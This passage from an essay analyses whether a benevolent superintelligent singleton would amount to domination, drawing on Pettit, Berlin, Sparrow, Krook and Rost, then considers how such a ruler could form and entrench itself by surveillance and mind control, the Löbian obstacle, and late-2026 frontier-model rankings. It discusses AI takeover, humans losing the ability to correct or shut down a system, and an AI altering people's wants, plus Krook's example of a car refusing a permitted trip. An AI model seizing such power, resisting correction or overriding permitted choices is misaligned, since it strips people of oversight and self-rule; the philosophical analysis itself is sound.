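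More ladders would not satisfy everyone, because people can rank the ladders too. The best chess player in a village knows there is a world champion. Willemyns gives a reason to worry less about this, drawing on the French literary scholar René Girard, who held that people learn what to want by copying others. People may aspire to be like someone remote, such as a saint or a celebrity, but they don't become that person's rival, because the two move in separate social worlds. The village champion is therefore more likely to resent a nearby player than the world champion.

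### Competing for the ruler's favour

If machines do all the productive work and one ruler hands out the results, a person can no longer get ahead by making something. The obvious remaining way to get ahead is to persuade the ruler. Economists call this rent-seeking: spending resources to obtain a larger share of existing wealth instead of creating more. Their standard model of it comes from Gordon Tullock.

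Ten people want a prize worth 100, perhaps a house on the best part of the coast. Each can spend money or effort on winning the ruler over, and nobody gets back what they spend. A person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If one person spends x and the other nine spend S between them, that person can expect to gain

100x / (x + S) − x.

An extra unit of spending is worthwhile as long as it adds more than 1 to the expected prize, which happens when 100S / (x + S)² is greater than 1. When all ten people spend the same amount, S is 9x and the expression simplifies to 9/x, which equals 1 when x is 9. Each person therefore spends 9, and together they use up 90 competing for a prize of 100. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 10 on average, so the expected gain after spending 9 is 1.

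They would all be better off if they agreed to spend 1 each, since their chances would be the same and they would use up only 10 in total. But anyone who then secretly spent 21 would have a 70% chance of winning, for an expected gain of 49. The waste grows with the number of rivals, from 50 with two people to 99 with a hundred.

Now suppose that the ruler draws the winner by lot, and nothing anyone does can affect the draw. Each person still has a one-in-ten chance worth 10, but spending would only reduce that amount, so the best choice is to spend nothing. The group keeps the 90 that it would otherwise have wasted. Human officials struggle to make this promise credible, because they have friends, debts and careers. A superintelligence that had no use for bribes and couldn't be flattered might manage it, provided that people couldn't lobby a human behind it instead.

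Other rules would bring some of the spending back. If the ruler gave the house to whoever needed it most, people would gain by appearing needy. The ruler might see through the pretence, but some people would actually make themselves needier, for instance by letting their current house fall down. If the ruler rewarded achievement, people would put their effort into achieving things, and not all of that effort would be wasted. Even the lottery leaves nine people wanting the house, though they may find it easier to accept bad luck than a judgement against them.

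### Removing the desire for rank

So far the ruler has had to work around a fixed desire for rank, but a ruler that could change what people want could remove that desire. In Imas and Madarász's model, it would only need to reduce α to zero. The person who valued the print at $4 would then pay $4 whoever else had one, so giving everybody a copy would be pure gain. A similar change would settle the dispute between the two islanders who each want more land than the other.

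In the coin-flip experiment, about half of the participants showed no taste for excluding others, and a fifth leaned the other way. If the ruler made everyone like them in this respect, the population would still resemble people who already exist. The ruler would not have to worry much about idleness either. Henderson, in *Some status games are worth playing*, recalls Adam Smith's story of a poor man's son who admires the rich and wears himself out to get houses and servants like theirs, then finds at the end of his life that they were hardly worth having. Smith thought the illusion that wealth is worth such effort was still useful, because it kept people industrious. With machines doing the work, the economy would no longer need it.

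The reply works against rivalry that comes from wanting to be ahead, but some rivalry has another source. Two people may love the same person, and one of them can end up unhappy even if neither cares about rank. Two sisters may both want the house they grew up in, and a perfect copy next door would not be a substitute. Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, repeats the point that a flawless reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* does not lower the price of the original. To end these conflicts as well, the ruler would have to make people indifferent between one person and another, or between a thing with a history and its duplicate. That is a much larger change than removing envy, and it would alter love and memory.

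### Games, sport and art

Most people who want competition to end are thinking of wars, bidding for houses and the scramble for jobs, and would be sorry to lose football. Henderson distinguishes status contests by who else benefits. Some matter mainly to the competitors. But scientists competing for prestige produce knowledge for everyone else, and athletes competing for glory entertain spectators. In the contest model, the 90 that the competitors spend is not all lost if it goes into training or research.

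The harm rivalry does also depends on what is at stake. A chess player wants to win but also wants the opponent to turn up and play well, and would rather lose a good game than have no game. The loser goes home to the same house and can decline to play next time. People need land and income, so they can't withdraw from competition over them. A ruler that guaranteed everyone a decent share of both, and didn't let people compete for its favour, could end most of the damage from rivalry without changing the desire to win. People would still compete, and some would take defeat badly.

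Art depends even less on beating anyone. Imas points out that after photography arrived in 1839, it took over much of the work of recording faces, and many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Yet painting went on to Impressionism and Cubism. He expects people in an automated economy to spend more of their time making things and performing for one another. His experiment with Mandel gives some reason to think they would still do so if they stopped caring about exclusivity. If a human-made print with many copies is worth $100, the only copy is worth $144, so more than two thirds of the only copy's price doesn't depend on others being unable to have one.

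Competitive sport could survive if a superintelligence removed only the pleasure people take in seeing others go without. Two tennis players could still want to win, and each could be glad that the other had a court to practise on. If the superintelligence removed every want that two people cannot both satisfy, however, it would have to remove the wish to win. The players could still hit the ball to each other for exercise or company, but they would have no reason to keep score.

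## The case that even kind rule would be slavery

Suppose the two tennis players who have stopped keeping score are healthy, rich and content, and the superintelligence that changed them means well. Many people would still feel that it had wronged the players. Some would object even if it had left their wish to win alone, because it could have removed that wish whenever it liked. These are different complaints, because a ruler could have the power to change what people want without ever using it.

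### Three ways to be unfree

On the simplest account, people are unfree when somebody stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called the absence of such interference negative liberty. In Berlin's view, someone who can't jump ten feet in the air has lost no political freedom, because no other person is preventing it. But if other people leave someone less than a certain minimum of room to act, he thought the word "enslaved" might fit. He had only human interference in mind, though the idea extends easily to a machine that closes off options on purpose.

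A ruler that supplied everything without forbidding anything would pass this test. Berlin accepted that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave subjects a great deal of liberty, because how far a government interferes is a separate question from who governs. Self-government may protect liberty better on the whole, but he saw no necessary connection between the two. A singleton that enforced only a few background laws might interfere less than many democracies do.

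The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that this leaves out the most important kind of unfreedom. He revived an older republican tradition, in which a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition from 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do this "with impunity and at will".
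3. The interference would affect at least some of the choices open to the other party.

A singleton meets the first condition almost by definition, and the third applies to nearly every choice people have. It also has impunity, because nobody can punish it. Only "at will" is open to argument, since a machine might be unable to want to harm anyone. Pettit's account is more lenient than Berlin's in one respect. If a friend locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard, Pettit doesn't count this as domination as long as the alcoholic keeps control of the arrangement.

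A third account concerns self-direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, people can be unfree even when nobody obstructs them, if an unwanted passion keeps them from pursuing their true interests. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this as a conflict between wants and wants about wants. His example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) uses this idea to describe autonomous people as guided by who they want to be as well as by impulse.

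A ruler that promised to meet every want would have to choose between the addict's craving for the drug and the addict's wish to be rid of that craving. If it kept supplying the drug, the addict would be as unfree as before. If it removed the craving at the addict's request, it would arguably make the addict freer than any human government could. But it could also end the conflict by removing the wish to be rid of the craving. In later replies to critics, Frankfurt held that people could be fully responsible for what they did even if a manipulator had given them a whole new character, as long as they endorsed their wants. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has to consider where a want came from as well as whether the person endorses it.

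The coast with room for forty households shows how far the three accounts can come apart.

| What the ruler does | Interference? | Domination? | Loss of self-direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds enough coastal homes for all hundred households | No | Yes | No |
| Admits forty households and bars sixty | Yes, for the sixty | Yes | No |
| Secretly removes sixty households' wish to live there, and bars nobody | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the origin of a want matters |

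The last row is awkward for the first account, because the ruler hasn't closed the coast and any of the sixty households could move there if it wanted to. The domination column is the same in every row, because Pettit's test depends on what the ruler could do to people, whatever it actually does.

### People as pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might take control and, "if we're lucky", decide to keep people as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that becoming a pet would be a disaster however kind the owner was. Another philosopher, Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

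1. People should want freedom.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, so those who want to avoid domination should not want one.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most people accept the first premise, and Pettit adds that justice, democracy and national sovereignty all depend on freedom. The second follows from his definition of freedom as the absence of domination. He compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack. The horse goes where it likes, but only until the rider decides otherwise.

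The third premise needs more support, because it says that even a friendly machine would dominate people. Few doubt that a superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, but it is harder to show that its power would be arbitrary. Pettit calls power arbitrary when the people affected have no reliable control over it, so a ruler could have excellent reasons for everything it did and still hold arbitrary power.

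Sparrow considers several ways a friendly machine might rule people without enslaving them. It might interfere only when this was good for people, but Sparrow replies that it would still be a dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. He answers that a government has to listen to its citizens because they can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might try to make it incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could, and wonders whether a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent at all.

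He also applies Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even when one is much richer than the other. People could not deal with a superintelligence this way, because they would not be its equals.

Luck uses an analogy to explain why this matters so much. People board planes, despite the small risk of a crash, because they will probably arrive safely. Suppose instead that the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived after several traumatic days. People would stay home without needing to know the odds of a crash. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, people could decide against building one without working out how likely an unfriendly one was.

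Some philosophers reject Pettit's account of freedom and defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference. Hamilton names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among them. Kramer's best-known example is a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but wants only to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the neighbours are as free as they would be without him, because he is so unlikely to interfere. He and Carter can also explain, without appealing to unused power, what is wrong with having a kind master. A slave who must stay on the master's good side can't be rude to him and go unpunished, so some options are already closed to the slave.

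The two sides disagree only when a power is never used and doesn't affect how anyone behaves. A singleton that hands out land, energy and income is unlikely to be such a case. Hamilton points out that a slave will usually do what his master wants without waiting for an order, and Pettit gives the example of someone who flatters a bad-tempered spouse to keep the peace. A ruler that assigned houses by lottery and ignored flattery would be more like the giant in the cave, but people would still have to trust it not to change the rules.

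Hamilton also reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves less to officials' discretion, and isn't swayed by hunger or pride. This is plausible for a program that applies published rules to loan applications, if citizens can challenge the results and its makers can't use it to impose their own will. It is much less plausible for a superintelligence that sets goals and makes plans, since that looks very much like having a will.

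### Would a good God be a tyrant too?

Luck replies to Sparrow by applying the same argument to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne derives perfect goodness. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control or remove God. If Sparrow is right that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it seems they should not want God to exist either. Many people who admire Pettit's account of freedom would be surprised to be committed to this conclusion.

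Luck looks for a relevant difference between the two cases, and takes four possibilities from Sparrow's own argument.

The obvious difference between God and a machine is that God is perfectly good by nature, while a machine is friendly only if its makers succeed. On Pettit's definition this doesn't affect whether there is domination, because people have no control in either case, as Luck observes. But it does affect how much they have to fear, because a believer can be certain that God will never turn cruel, and nobody could be as certain about a machine. Some of the comfort people take in the idea of a good God may come from that certainty, and it would not carry over to a machine.

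A good God might consider people's wishes before sending a flood, and a friendly machine might do the same, but people could overthrow neither of them. Consultation therefore doesn't distinguish the machine's rule from God's either.

Luck has a good answer to Sparrow's doubt that a machine unable to form certain desires could be an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Theists regard God as an agent even though God can't form any immoral or irrational desire. A machine that couldn't want to harm people might therefore be an agent too. This makes a safe superintelligence easier to conceive of, but not easier to build.

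The eyeball test fails for God even more clearly than for a machine, since God's power is greater.

The parallel therefore holds for domination, but it doesn't refute Sparrow, because one can accept its conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for instance, has written that he hopes there is no God. People also can't decide whether God exists, but they can decide whether to build a superintelligence, and creating a master is different from making peace with one who already exists.

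Luck's second argument accepts that a superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether this would be bad. He imagines a future in which new technologies corrupt humanity, and people decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one version, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the massacre goes ahead. In the other, it stops them. The second future is clearly better, though people there have a master. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

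He finds support for this in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents will always have some power to interfere arbitrarily with their children, since removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks families should have as little of this power as possible. Luck adds that outsiders should respect parents' freedom too, up to a point. They shouldn't step in when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, but they should if a parent burns a child with a cigarette.

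These examples show that it can be right to overrule people, but most republicans would agree with that. The police may stop a murderer, and Pettit doesn't object as long as citizens control the police. To justify a singleton, Luck would have to show that the power to stop atrocities must belong to someone nobody can check. The comparison with parents is also weak. Children grow up, and a court can remove them from a parent who burns them. Luck acknowledges important differences between children and adults, and he doesn't claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

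### Why the usual remedies fail

When an institution dominates people, republican theorists normally recommend changing it by narrowing its mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing the people in charge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that these remedies cannot remove domination that comes from a gap in ability. Replacing one superintelligence with another would leave the gap as wide as before.

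Rost tests this on a much milder arrangement than a singleton. In his case the superintelligence tries to fulfil its mandate, and a constitution limits it to a few tasks, such as monitoring treaties. National and local governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must vote periodically to renew it. He then asks whether the arrangement meets six conditions:

- Citizens can accept its authority as legitimate.
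- It has to account for its actions.
- People can correct it or shut it down.
- It doesn't dominate anyone.
- It leaves decisions to lower levels of government wherever they can handle them.
- Society can cope if it fails.

The arrangement fails four of the six for reasons that better technology wouldn't fix. Better institutions might fix two of these failures: the system would tend to take over more and more decisions, and everything would depend on a single machine. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and domination, can't be solved without new political theory.

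His comparison with central banks shows why. Legislators know less about money than the independent central bank they oversee, but they can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials, and appoint new ones. If one of these checks is weak, the others may hold. But all of them depend on the legislators' ability to judge the bank's performance for themselves. With a superintelligence, overseers would lose that ability, so all the checks would weaken together. People might keep a legal right to switch the machine off, but they couldn't tell when to use that right, and perhaps couldn't enforce it.

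Powerful rulers have sometimes given up power voluntarily. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, which he dealt with in sixteen days before resigning. Rost notes that Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Rost sees a real possibility that a superintelligence would also decide it should accept correction. This would make it a better ruler, but its subjects would still depend on its decision, so by Pettit's test they would not be free.

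One could object that Rost's test guarantees failure, because he takes its conditions largely from democratic theory and applies them to a being he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions meet the same conditions to varying degrees, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and emergency powers doing worse on correction. That shows the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could ever meet them. Rost partly concedes this, saying that some failures may reveal a limit of the theory rather than a fault in the ruler.

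Greater ability alone also doesn't create domination. A chess program can beat everyone alive without having power over anybody. To dominate people, a machine must also control things they need or fear. The scenario assumes this control, but Rost's bounded system might not have it at first. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might keep one another in check. If they did, none would be a singleton, and people's freedom would depend on those goals staying different.

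### Happy slaves and wards of court

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, reaches a conclusion like Sparrow's without imagining that anyone seizes power. He makes four assumptions:

1. Humans have free will and autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing them.
2. AI will eventually be smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves would only give them worse lives.
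4. Institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones.

Krook assumes that the AI is perfectly aligned with human interests. People must then either follow its advice and give up running their own lives, or insist on their freedom and end up worse off. One of his examples is a self-driving car instructed to keep people from harm. Your best friend is having a birthday party on a rainy Sunday night, and the car won't take you on the grounds that the roads are dangerous, which may be true.

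As evidence that people are already handing over decisions, he cites dating apps that are testing automatic matchmaking and a study in which 23.1% of students said they used ChatGPT to draft assignments. These examples support the early part of the third assumption, but they don't show that delegation ends in a loss of control, because these people can still change their minds.

Most of the argument depends on the first assumption, which Krook defends with the example of the "happy slave". Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery claimed that slaves were content. The writer George Fitzhugh called them the happiest people in the world, and Senator James Henry Hammond described them as happy and unaspiring. Visitors from the North heard slaves singing in the fields and drew the same conclusion. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, corrected them in 1845: "Slaves sing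 most when they are most unhappy." Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

The history doesn't support such a general claim. Fitzhugh and Hammond had strong reasons to lie or to deceive themselves, and the people they described lived under threat of being whipped and of having their families sold away. Douglass shows that these slaves were not happy, but Krook's argument about a perfectly benevolent AI requires showing that even real happiness would not have compensated them for being enslaved. Krook also suggests that happiness in captivity may be a symptom, as in Stockholm syndrome, where hostages grow attached to their captors. But if every report of happiness by an unfree person counts as a symptom, no evidence could count against his theory.

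Douglass's testimony is still relevant because it shows that a master's account of his subjects is worth little, even when outsiders seem to confirm it. A singleton would probably control most of what anyone knew about how people were living, so if it announced that they were content, nobody could check.

Krook's other comparison is with conservatorship, in which an American judge decides that someone can't manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to do it. He thinks AI could end up placing all humans under one, for their own good. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily life from 2008 to 2021, even while she was touring. In 2021 she told a judge that she just wanted her life back.

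Spears's case is good evidence of how it feels when someone else makes all the decisions, but less clear evidence about *kind* guardianship, because she and her fans didn't believe the arrangement served her interests. She could also complain to a judge, and the conservatorship ended. Legal guardians answer to a higher authority. Rost similarly argues that under the theory that governments are trustees for their people, the people don't need to choose their trustees, but the arrangement must be revocable. A singleton that nobody could remove would at most have a guardian's duties, with nobody to enforce them.

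### When nobody objects

Spears knew she wanted her life back. The hardest case is a ruler that has changed people's wants so thoroughly that nobody wants theirs back. Douglass thought slaveholders had tried something similar by cruder means. He wrote that to make a contented slave, one had to make a thoughtless one, by darkening his mind and destroying his power to reason.

Berlin saw from this case that freedom can't be defined as the ability to do what one wishes. By that definition, people could become freer by wishing for less, and a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had designed for them would have liberated them. Berlin thought this was the opposite of political freedom. He compares giving up unattainable desires to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. Someone who gives up those desires might achieve serenity,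 as Stoics and Buddhist sages have, but he can't do more than he could before.

Pettit extends the argument. Suppose a doorkeeper can close any of the doors in front of you. Berlin is right that you can't free yourself by no longer wanting to go through the closed ones. By the same reasoning, Pettit says, you can't free yourself by charming the doorkeeper into leaving the doors open. In both cases you have adapted to someone else's power without removing it. Hamilton quotes Pettit's conclusion that a free person needs open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

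The philosopher Jon Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences, meaning wants that have changed to fit what people are allowed to have. His example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) was the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because adaptation happens without the person noticing. It can often be reversed, so the fox might find the grapes sweet again if someone lowered the branch.

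Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women in poor countries. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. Men there earned more and, unlike the women, could rise to better jobs. Jayamma didn't complain, because she regarded this as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction can't be the test of whether people live well. She asks instead what they are able to do and be, including whether they have any say in the political decisions that govern their lives. Contented people under a singleton might be very healthy and safe but have no such say.

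A defender of the ruler can reply that outside influences shape everyone's wants. Parents, teachers and advertisers influence people who never agreed to it, and nobody chooses their first language. If outside influence were enough to make a want inauthentic, hardly anyone would have an authentic want. This is a good reply to the idea that people must create themselves from nothing, but ordinary influences compete with one another. A child whose parents despise music can meet a teacher who loves it, whereas a singleton could make sure that no such teacher existed.

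It also matters whether people asked for the change. Someone who is sick of envying a neighbour might ask the superintelligence to take the envy away, and keep the right to have it back. This is close to Pettit's locked drinks cupboard, because the person stays in control. Suppose instead that the ruler removed everyone's envy overnight, and everyone was grateful in the morning. Their gratitude would show that the treatment had worked, but not that they would have agreed to it, since the treatment may have produced the gratitude too. A permanent change would also remove Elster's clue, because the old wants would not return even if the ruler gave people every opportunity. Researchers have proposed formal tests of which changes in wants are acceptable, but any such test needs a standpoint that the ruler has not altered.

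The ruler would not have people's consent even if it gave them only what they would have chosen if they had been wiser. In the same way, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation doesn't yet have the patient's consent. Berlin allowed that it can sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that they had really chosen it because their true selves wanted it all along. A superintelligence would make this claim more tempting, since it might correctly predict what a wiser version of someone would want.

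Even a generous ruler can't satisfy people's wish to be their own masters while it keeps ruling them. Douglass wrote in 1855 that a beaten and hungry slave wished for a better master, but that once he had a good one he wished to be his own. People under a kind singleton may come to feel the same way. To stay in power, it would have to refuse them or change what they want, and if it had promised to satisfy every want, it would have a strong reason to change what they want.

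### Freedom as a means

Some people think this case gives freedom too much importance. In their view, freedom is valuable because it lets people get what is good for them and avoid what is bad. If a ruler really knew better and cared about them, people would lose nothing by giving up control. Passengers on a plane don't want to fly it, and they don't feel enslaved by the pilot.

A passenger, however, gets off at the end of the flight, and a pilot who deliberately endangers passengers may go to prison. The difference matters even to someone who values freedom only as a means. Control lets people correct mistakes, and those who hand it over permanently are betting that the ruler will stay benevolent forever. They therefore have a practical reason to keep control unless the ruler's benevolence is certain. If it is certain, someone who values freedom only as a means has to say that nothing is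 lost.

Berlin found both views in John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that interference was bad in itself, and also that people needed freedom to discover the truth and develop independent characters. The second claim depends on evidence, and Berlin doubted it. He noted, citing Mill's Victorian critic James Stephen, that integrity and love of truth grow at least as often in severe communities, such as the Puritans of Scotland and New England, as in tolerant ones. A superintelligence might be even better at producing these traits. If so, people would have to defend freedom as valuable in itself.

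Berlin didn't think that this value outweighed everything else. He thought that a half-starved peasant needs food and medicine before personal liberty, and that it could be right to give up some freedom for the sake of justice or to relieve misery. He insisted only that people should admit what they were giving up. On this view, someone in a country at war might reasonably accept an all-powerful peacemaker, but they would still be accepting a master. Berlin's view seems more plausible than Krook's claim that no reward could compensate for a loss of autonomy, which would oblige people to choose self-rule even if it led to catastrophe.

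### How much of slavery would remain

The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defined a slave as someone over whom another exercises any of the powers of ownership. A kind singleton might never exercise most of these powers. With machines doing the work, it would have little reason to force anyone to labour, so its rule might not count as enslavement in an economic sense. It would have nobody to sell people to, and it would not need to beat them, break up their families or treat them with contempt. These things were a large part of what made slavery so terrible for the people who lived through it, and a comparison that leaves them out makes the historical crime seem smaller than it was.

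Other features of slavery would be present, some in a more complete form. Douglass could escape to the North, but a singleton that ruled the whole world would leave nowhere to run. Spears could appeal to a judge, but nobody would have authority over the singleton. Children would be born under its rule, as the children of slaves were born into slavery, and only the ruler could free them. If it changed its mind, nothing would stop it from inflicting the cruelties that had been missing.

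"Slavery" is therefore accurate in Pettit's sense of living at a master's mercy, though the word is misleading if it suggests a plantation. The ruler could soften its power by setting aside territory in which it promised never to intervene, or by publishing its rules and following them. These concessions would be worth having, but the ruler could withdraw them. To become a guardian in the legal sense, it would have to create a court that could actually dismiss it, and whoever controlled that court would then hold the highest power.

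## Whether one system could hold all power, and what it would gain from ruling people

Whether a kind master would enslave people is a separate question from whether such a master could exist and what it would want with subjects. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, or single ruling power. In 2005 he left the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

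### Why a singleton might form and last

He argues partly from history. People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and later added regional alliances and global institutions. If political units keep getting bigger, there will eventually be only one. The trend is clear over ten thousand years but less so over the last hundred. The European empires broke up, and the United Nations grew from 51 member states in 1945 to 193. Most international bodies still can't force a powerful state to comply.

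Bostrom also describes a faster route. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision) might put someone far ahead of everyone else. The leader could then use its advantage to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most to its own security.

People might also agree to create a singleton if they became desperate enough about arms races and the other problems he wants it to solve. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. He adds that if the risks outweigh the benefits, people may see this and resist.

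Once a singleton existed, better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control might let it stop any challenge from within, and it could then last forever. Mind control would serve here to keep the singleton in power, whether or not it made anyone content. Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make it harder for a singleton to hold power if it depended on strong central control. But encryption protects messages and does little against surveillance by camera.

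### Whether it could hold together

In the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy argues that no ruler of this kind could remain a single agent with fixed goals. He grants that AI might improve itself until it far surpassed humanity, but he expects this to produce a new population of competing powers, because minds and states are only ever partly unified, and mostly while they struggle against something outside themselves.

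He argues that a successful set of values changes the world until the values no longer fit it. He writes that Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but its success has since made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. People cope by letting their values change. A machine that remade the world in a few years would face the same problem much sooner.

This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler's values would stay fixed. But a ruler can change its values and remain supreme, which is what Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. If Tivy is right, people who would accept a singleton because it was kind when it took over have the most to worry about.

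Tivy's argument about a ruler's parts is more threatening to the singleton itself. It would have to delegate to govern a world. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities develop interests of their own, and he thinks this happens even when they agree on ultimate values, because they need the same space and resources. With no foreign enemy to unite them, each would try to become more independent of the rest. He expects occasional wars, in which the parts would drop any value that didn't help them win.

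His examples all come from human institutions, whose members have their own careers and can't read one another's minds. Copies of one program might share a goal completely and be able to inspect each other's code. But copies that work in different places learn different things, and Yamakawa's imaginary agents came into conflict despite sharing a goal. The economist Joshua Gans suggested in 2018 that a superintelligence might not seize all resources because it couldn't be sure of controlling the AIs it sent to get them. None of this can be tested yet, because no superintelligence exists. A singleton would survive conflicts among its parts as long as its top level could still settle them, just as a government survives disputes between its ministries.

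A singleton would not have to be permanent to change what people want, because even one that lasted two hundred years would govern about eight generations. And even its collapse might not free anyone. Tivy himself thinks that AGI, if it works, will cause human extinction.

### What Gödel and Löb add

Tivy supports his case with mathematics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent two decades looking for a design for an agent that could prove its goals would stay stable as it improved itself, but didn't find one. Tivy connects this failure to a family of results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

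Löb's theorem is the most relevant result. A proof system trusts itself about a statement A if it can prove "if I can prove A, then A is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that such a system can then prove A itself, so it can trust itself only about statements it can already prove. The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence L that amounts to "if the system can prove L, then A is true".

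1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L and "L is provable" together imply A, so the system can prove A.
3. The system can follow this reasoning too. It therefore proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
4. Because it trusts itself about A, it can go further and prove "if L is provable, then A is true".
5. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
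6. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and step 4 gives it A.

Let A be "0 = 1". If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that 0 equals 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable.

This is a problem for a machine that acts only on proof and wants to build a smarter successor. It would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the machine would have to prove its own rules sound, which Löb's theorem doesn't allow. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be a weaker reasoner than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

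Researchers have found partial ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can prove it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that avoid the problem.

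The obstacle may also have little to do with the machines people are building. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it concerns agents that act only on proofs, whereas AI's recent success has come from statistical learning. Systems that learn this way act on estimates, which they can revise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* finds it plausible that a reasoner using revisable estimates could trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

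So the mathematics doesn't establish Tivy's conclusion, and he calls it only "suggestive". A system that can't prove its own reliability may still be reliable. People can't prove that they will hold the same values in twenty years, but some of them do. Löb's theorem doesn't imply that a ruler's parts will fight each other, and it applies to a machine with or without rivals. It does remove one kind of guarantee, because even if a singleton might stay stable for a million years, everyone, including the singleton, may be unable to prove beforehand that it will.

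### Where the developers stand in late 2026

Bostrom's fast route requires one developer to get decisively ahead, and on public evidence none has. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In late October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. According to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), a month later Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models and were tied again at about 174. Anthropic was somewhat ahead in revenue and in the computing power it had committed to buy.

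The lead also changes from one field to another. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in programming (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was again weak at software engineering.

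Even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average only four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, a gap of 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Google's 3-point deficit in October equaled about six weeks. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to anyone hoping to disable a rival. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in that field.

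These systems are also well short of superintelligence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

But public scores can't settle the matter, because the companies have stronger models they haven't released. Parekh describes an OpenAI chart of how well its models predict text before any training in specific skills. Lower scores are better, and GPT-6 Astra is at about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and an unreleased model at 0.73. That would put the unreleased model a little more than one release ahead of what the public can use. Each company measures this on its own data, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Google has something similar.

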